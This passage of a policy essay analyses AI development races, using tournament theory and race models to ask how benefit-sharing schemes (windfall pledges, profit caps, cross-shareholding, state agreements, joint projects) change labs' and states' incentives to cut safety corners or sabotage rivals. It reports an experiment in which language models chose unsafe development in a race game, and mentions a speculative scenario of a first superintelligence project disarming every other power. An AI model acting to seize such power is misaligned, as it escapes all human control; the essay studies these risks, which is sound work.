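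κ and π enter the formula only as a product, so halving π has the same effect as halving κ. This follows from his model, though he doesn't state it. Pooling half the prize equally therefore has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. The period lengthens from 18 to 29.4 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. This is consistent with the 48.7 percent risk he reports separately for a case in which π is 0.25.

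The same arithmetic works for the other ways of sharing. If labs thought the pooling promise had an even chance of being kept, the threshold would fall only from 8.3 to 6.4 percent a month, compared with 4.5 percent if they were certain of it. Giving half the prize to outsiders would lower it to 5.8 percent. Guaranteed sharing among the labs does better here because it gives each lab more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it more willing to slow down. Paying only the losers would lower the threshold to about 2.6 percent. Gan finds a risk of 33 percent at a threshold of 2.75 percent, so the risk would be about a third.

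The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as a scenario, not estimates. He chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Discounting and the shared danger explain little of that spending in his model, so the contest has to explain the rest. The large effect of the contest is therefore partly a result of how he chose κ.

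How much removing the contest reduces risk also depends on other conditions. Removing it closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it would close only 39 percent if each lab first had to count all the danger its own research creates. When Gan assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed, removing the contest lowers it to about 10 percent, a much smaller drop. And if labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems. Labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, and compression would not have this benefit.

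Delay also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. In the model, labs earn nothing from customers along the way, and the public gains nothing from having better AI sooner. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is small could reasonably count the additional 11 months as a loss, as an employer would.

### How much delay an attack would need to cause

The labs in Gan's model can't sabotage each other, but his formula for the odds of winning shows what they would gain if they could. If two labs were evenly matched, one would have to delay the other by about 11 months to raise its own chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, the shift of 0.2 in the earlier example. If the contest were half as decisive, the same delay would raise that chance to only about 60 percent. Halving how decisive the contest is therefore weakens the motive for sabotage about as much as halving the prize gap does.

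With three evenly matched labs, delaying one rival by 11 months raises the attacker's chance of winning from 33 to 41 percent, and the third lab gains as much without doing anything. Even knocking the rival out would raise the attacker's chance only to 50 percent. Small delays are worth little in this model, so brief disruptions would be worthwhile only if they took few resources. A lab would gain far more from them in a contest where the first to arrive takes everything.

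Sabotage also slows development, so some of it might make everyone safer. Gan finds that two racing labs take 27.7 months with a 53 percent risk, so an attack that drove one of three labs out could lower the danger. But an attack might damage safety work instead. When he cuts the rate at which labs learn about safety by a quarter, the risk from racing rises from 75 to 89 percent. His model also leaves out retaliation and war. Sabotage can do good where it discourages useless effort, but that argument is weak here because attackers can't be sure which kind of work they will destroy.

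### Two experiments with an AI race

Two papers from 2026 report experiments that resemble AI development more closely than office tournaments do. In the first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies, and 340 finished. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

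Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent version, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect to earn about 7.

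People nevertheless chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and the 90 percent versions, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference. The rate was 64 percent in the 10 percent version, but they added that version later, and about 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. This makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Players' general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

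A post hoc analysis showed that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the odds that he would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

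The second experiment, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), put seven language models into the same race and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. The share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Instructing a model to be more or less willing to take risks changed its share by 50 to 98 percentage points. The share did not rise or fall steadily across races with three, four and five players.

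It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model and found that it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They call their findings exploratory. The models' choices are better evidence of how these models respond to particular instructions than of how AI companies or states would behave.

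Neither experiment tests whether a narrower prize gap reduces sabotage. Both fixed the prize at 100 and gave the loser none of it. Players also couldn't slow a rival down. An Unsafe choice reduced the rival's earnings for that round by 0.4 units but didn't change the rival's position in the race. The copying found among the human players could matter for sabotage if people also answer attacks with attacks, but neither experiment let players attack a rival's progress.

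Small changes to the game could test this. The experimenters could keep the total prize at 100 and randomly assign pairs to races that pay the winner and loser either 100 and 0 or 75 and 25, while letting players pay to push a rival back half a step. In another version, the loser would get the 25 only if the winner chose to hand it over, which would show how much a promise to share is worth when players have reason to doubt it. To study preventive sabotage, they could add a player who can't win but loses money if a particular rival wins.

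## Benefit-sharing proposals and how much of the gap they would close

The best-known proposals for sharing the gains from AI mostly aim to spread wealth more fairly or to support people who lose their jobs. Some proponents add that sharing would make rivals less eager to race. That less racing would also mean less sabotage is an inference from Lazear's theory. The inference is weaker because most of the money would go to the public or to poorer countries, while a rival has most reason to hold back if it expects to be paid itself.

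### A pledge to give away windfall profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they make this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The amount would depend on how a company's profit compares with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

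In a worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

A donation of that size would do little to prevent sabotage. In the earlier example, winning was worth 100 more than losing, and money made up 60 of that. Giving the public 10 percent of the money would narrow the gap only to about 94, but the attack remained worthwhile until the gap fell to 75. To reduce the gap to 75, the winner would have to give away about 42 percent of its profit. At the proposed rates, a company would give away that share only if its profit alone reached about 38 percent of gross world product.

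O'Keefe and colleagues call the rates preliminary. They also wanted signatories to stay competitive with companies that hadn't signed, which is a reason to keep rates low. They link the clause to rivalry in one sentence, saying that spreading benefits across borders "could diminish adversarial international competition for the benefits of AI".

For a company that had a 1 percent chance of such profits in 2019, they also estimated that the promise would cost about $650 million in present value, some 57 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10 percent a year, the approximate rate they mention, gives nearly $1 billion.) The promise is cheap because winning is unlikely. It becomes far more expensive once a company is the clear favourite, which is when its rivals most need to believe it.

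*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues to work out how a pledge would change a race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, so e is the prize gap.

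Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's. If both choose safety s, the runner-up can catch up by cutting its safety by 0.2. Winning would then be worth s − 0.2, while losing is worth 0.5s, so the runner-up gains from the cut whenever s is above 0.4. The leader therefore limits its safety to 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner must give half its profit to causes, and every company values money given to them 80 percent as much as money it keeps. Winning without a disaster is then worth 0.9 and losing 0.65. The runner-up gains from cutting corners only if s is above 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent. Both companies' expected payoffs rise, the leader's from 0.40 to about 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to about 0.47.

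Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. In a typical two-company case, both gain even if the winner gives everything away, as long as they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing from signing.

The model covers cutting corners on safety, but its companies can't sabotage each other. The result is less encouraging if they can. In the example, if there is no disaster, the pledge halves the gap between winning and losing, from 0.5 to 0.25. But it also makes a disaster less likely, so there is more likely to be a prize to win. Multiplying each gap by the chance of avoiding a disaster gives 0.20 without the pledge and 0.18 with it. A company that could swap places with its rival through sabotage would therefore expect to gain only a tenth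 less with the pledge than without it, even though the pledge cuts the chance of disaster by more than half.

### OpenAI's cap and its charter

OpenAI once had a rule similar in spirit to the Windfall Clause. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that any return to shareholders above a high limit would go to a non-profit, which could distribute the money as it saw fit. They knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. Anthropic's legal form, for instance, allows it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests but doesn't oblige it to give profits away.

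OpenAI reports in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has since completed a recapitalization, after nearly a year of discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company now consists of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group, which it says will work together to make AI useful to everyone.

A profit cap narrows the gap only when profit exceeds the cap, while a foundation that owns shares narrows it in proportion to profit. If investors may keep at most 200, the cap takes nothing from a profit of 100 and 800 from a profit of 1,000. A foundation with a quarter of the shares would receive 25 in the first case and 250 in the second. The cap has the most effect when the prize is enormous, which is the case that matters most for a race to advanced AI.

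Even a strict cap on investors' returns narrows the gap only for investors. The people running a company may want to win for other reasons, and a non-profit that expects to receive the returns above the cap may want to win as much as any investor. A cap at one company also doesn't protect that company from rivals, who would receive none of the money.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

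If OpenAI kept this promise, it would have no reason to sabotage the leading project just when that project was closest to winning. But the promise could also make the race worse, because it adds OpenAI's help to the prize for getting ahead and so gives other contestants more reason to try to get close first. OpenAI would also decide which projects qualified, and a project run by a hostile state presumably wouldn't qualify.

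No other contestant had to do the same for OpenAI. In Gan's model of three labs, one-sided restraint achieves little. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it would fall to 6 percent if all three slowed down.

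According to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise. A copy of the charter from June still contained it, so OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasising the promise without formally withdrawing it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people "do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

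Altman's remark connects sharing with less destructive competition, and it is about power rather than money. Whether sharing power would work depends on what people receive. A company that sells everyone access to its models keeps the models and can withdraw access later.

### Owning part of the winner

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more corporations with shareholders from around the world develop AGI under rules set by a government. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that the companies would have to accept investment from individuals and foreign governments. Bostrom considers the model robust because it relies on property rights, which people have tested in practice far more than any newly designed institution.

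The abstract of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* says the model has advantages in inclusiveness, practicality and what it calls incentive compatibility, but also calls it "very imperfect". The argument that the model would reduce sabotage comes from tournament theory. If each of two contestants owned a quarter of the other, the winner would keep 45 of the 60 in profit and the loser would receive 15. The money part of the gap would fall from 60 to 30, as it did when the winner put half its profit into a common pot. Sabotage that reduced the rival's eventual profit would also cost the saboteur money, as with any true share in a rival's output.

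Shareholding has practical advantages over a promise because investors already own their shares when the race ends, and selling shares doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. But investors have to pay for their shares, so the poorest countries would get little unless somebody bought shares for them. Wide ownership among small investors wouldn't deter sabotage, because they couldn't carry it out. The shares would have to belong to rival companies or the states behind them, and a government worried about espionage may not want a hostile state to own shares in its leading AI company.

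A minority stake also brings little control. A state that owned a tenth of a foreign AI company would receive a tenth of its dividends but couldn't stop the host government from using the company's AI for military purposes.

### Sharing between states

Dennis and colleagues make the clearest case that sharing could slow a race between countries. They divide international benefit-sharing into three kinds: giving others the resources to develop AI, giving them access to finished systems, and giving them money. Leading AI states could promise some of these benefits to other states, so that losing the race would seem less harmful. If the promise is credible, a recipient may do better by cutting its own investment in AI than by entering a risky race.

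For example, a state that has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, and must spend 8 to compete, expects to gain 2. An offer of 5 to stay out is better only if the state thinks the other side is more than 40 percent likely to pay.

A state that accepts such an offer is no longer competing for rank, so it has less reason to sabotage, though it may still fear the winner. Dennis and colleagues mostly have in mind states that are well behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats benefit-sharing as a way to persuade states outside the frontier to sign a safety treaty. Those states would be useful signatories, but the most capable saboteurs are probably the leading states.

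Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) say in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Dennis and colleagues describe how either country could use access to its AI to win allies and gain market share. This kind of sharing could widen the gap, because the winner of the race would gain influence over the countries that depend on its systems.

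Only one passage in their report directly concerns payments to a rival. They suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer competing states limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. Such a programme would address fear as well as money, but they expect it to face greater political and security obstacles.

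The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't appear to close the gap. In Gan's account, it involves safety controls, audits and meetings where the companies set standards, none of which requires the companies to share gains with each other or anyone else.

Some researchers would rather share control of AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that countries develop it together, using the example of Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran a global satellite communications network. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The proposal goes further than narrowing the gap, because members would no longer compete to build AGI first. However, a country left outside would face a stronger rival than before.

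*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage. It describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging its project, which could mean anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading states are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

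Deterrence makes the prize harder to win without making it smaller. It may also conflict with benefit-sharing. The threat of sabotage is credible only if rivals are willing to attack, and a state that expects a large share of a project's gains would lose money by sabotaging it. Sharing could therefore make a reckless developer less afraid of attack. This inference suggests that a state relying on deterrence should be careful about promising its rivals a large share before all sides agree on safety rules.

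*Against racing to AGI* raises the more immediate danger of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only deterrent left, which would risk nuclear war.

The next table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | When it binds | Part of the gap it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | The public worldwide | When profit passes 0.1 percent of gross world product | Money |
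| OpenAI's former profit cap | OpenAI's shareholders | A non-profit | When returns pass a high limit | Money |
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI, by giving up the race | A rival project it trusts | When that project is close to success | Money and power, for OpenAI only |
| Open global investment | Investors, who buy shares | Shareholders worldwide | From the date of purchase | Money |
| Sharing by leading states | States at the frontier | Mostly states behind it | When an agreement takes effect | Money, and fear if rivals are included |
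| Joint international project | The leading country, by giving up control | Member states | From the start of the project | Power and fear |
| Deterrence by sabotage | The attacker and its target | Nobody | When a state tries to dominate | None |

### Whether a winner would keep its promise

A company that has already won the contest has less need of its rivals' restraint. It would save money by breaking its promise to share the gains, and may lose little more than its reputation. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use contractual loopholes or creative accounting to escape the Windfall Clause, or ignore it altogether. They think careful drafting could solve part of this problem, but that the clause alone probably can't stop a company determined not to pay.

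Bova and colleagues call the clause "highly credible" in the narrow sense that, in their model, a company that finds out it is leading usually still prefers the clause to having none, because without it everyone would cut corners. In the example above, the leader expects about 0.65 with the clause and 0.40 without it. Once it has won and avoided disaster, though, it gets 0.9 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. The model therefore explains why a company would stay in the agreement during the race, but not why it would pay afterwards. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

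The winner in that example has little temptation to break its promise because it values the good causes almost as much as its own profit. The temptation would be larger if the money went to a rival it disliked. A promise to pay the rival is therefore the one a winner would most like to break, even though it does the most to discourage an attack.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. This would protect a company from being the only one to give up its profits, but it wouldn't make the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues would have companies start with small payments as they approach windfall profits, to show whether the clause works before large sums are at stake. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that differences between English and Delaware law could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom. It also considers whether a company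 could avoid the obligation by paying dividends.

Selling shares in advance is a stronger remedy because a winner that broke its promise would have to take away something its rivals already own, rather than just refuse to pay. Contestants could also deposit assets with a third party, which would give them to the rivals if the winner broke its promise. The deposit would need to be worth at least as much as the payment it secures, and the third party would have to remain beyond the winner's control.

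States are harder to hold to their promises than companies, because no court can reliably enforce agreements between states. Dennis and colleagues point to foreign aid, where the United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income. In 2023, only five of 31 countries exceeded that target. Most rich countries don't give even this small share in ordinary times, so a rival has good reason to doubt that one of them would hand over a large part of the gains from AI.

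Every remedy fails if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore all outside pressure. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers it plausible that the first project to build superintelligence could quickly disarm every other military power and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought describes this as speculative, but contestants who believe it will give little weight to promises of later payment, however carefully drafted.

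### Money and the fear of domination

A state that expects its rival to conquer it won't feel much safer if it is offered a tenth of the conqueror's profits. In the earlier example, sharing all the money equally still left a gap of 40.

This objection is weaker for companies in the same country, whose government could also enforce the payments. Taxes might achieve the same thing, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They prefer to start with a voluntary clause because only individual companies have to agree to it, and it could distribute money across borders more easily than most taxes.

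Between states, sharing control as well as money would work better than sharing money alone. Members of a joint project could have a say over how it uses its AI, and each would have staff inside the project who could see whether another member was preparing to misuse it. The other members would still fear the leading country if it could leave and take the technology with it. The leading country would also give up more than any other member, so it is likely to agree only if it doubts that it can stay ahead or fears the race itself.

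A cheaper way to make defeat less frightening is for each side to accept limits on military uses of AI that the other can verify, though these limits are only as reliable as the verification.

### More contestants and less investment

Guaranteed shares could draw more contestants into the race. If every loser receives 15, anyone who can enter for less than 15 has a reason to do so, even with no chance of winning. The simplest solution is to pay the same amount to those who stay out. Dennis and colleagues propose something similar, offering states benefits so that they won't start risky projects of their own.

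Gan's model suggests that sharing would still help even if a few more labs entered the race. With three labs and no sharing, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083 (the 8.3 percent a month given earlier). A fourth lab raises this threshold to 10.6 percent a month and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. If the winner shares half the prize equally with all the labs, the threshold for four labs falls to about 5.8 percent, well below the original 8.3. With sharing, it would take seven labs to push the threshold back above 8.3 percent.

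So a few additional entrants wouldn't cancel the benefit of sharing in this model. But Gan's main version assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger when all of them spend the same share of computing power on research. If each additional lab brings its own chance of an accident, entry does more harm. Dennis and colleagues also cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who worry that having more developers would increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing.

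Sharing could also discourage investment. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to abandon its capped-profit model to attract investors. Investors who disliked the cap could put their money into a competitor that had none. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, though investors could still move their money out of AI.

The proposed Windfall Clause leaves a company with at least half of every additional dollar, so the company would always gain by earning more. Some loss of investment might be welcome if slower development is safer, as it is in Gan's model. But Dennis and colleagues point out that people would then wait longer for economic growth and better health care, and that the delay could be especially harmful to developing countries.

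### Sharing technology instead of money

Sharing technology can bring a lagging competitor close enough to the leader to make sabotage worthwhile. Dennis and colleagues report a related finding by Stafford and colleagues that sharing certain AI technologies gives a lagging state a better chance of winning and so draws it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

By the same reasoning, sharing technology with a lagging lab can make it more worthwhile for that lab to attack the leader. Under Gan's formula for the odds of winning, a lab two years behind its only rival has about a 14 percent chance of winning the prize. Delaying the leader by 11 months raises that chance to about 27 percent, a gain of 13 percentage points. If the leader first shares enough technology to bring the lagging lab level, the same attack raises the lab's chance from 50 to 70 percent. At a prize gap of 100, the value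 of the attack rises from 13 to 20, so an attack that costs 15 becomes worthwhile.

Sharing computing power and training methods helps a rival build its own frontier systems, while sharing access to a finished medical or educational system does much less to close the lead, provided the developer controls how people use it. To reduce sabotage, leaders should therefore share money and useful applications before computing power and training methods.

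Complete sharing would have the opposite effect from partial sharing. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so each one takes account of all the danger it adds. The labs slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. A lab would also gain nothing by delaying a rival, since the delay would slow its own progress too.

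Real releases fall well short of this because labs publish late and keep some of their work private. Both habits restore part of the advantage of being ahead. Publishing also gives findings to foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of his model, and to people who want to use AI to cause harm. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a capability has spread widely, it may be practically impossible to take back. A failed experiment in publishing everything therefore can't simply be stopped, as one in sharing money could be.
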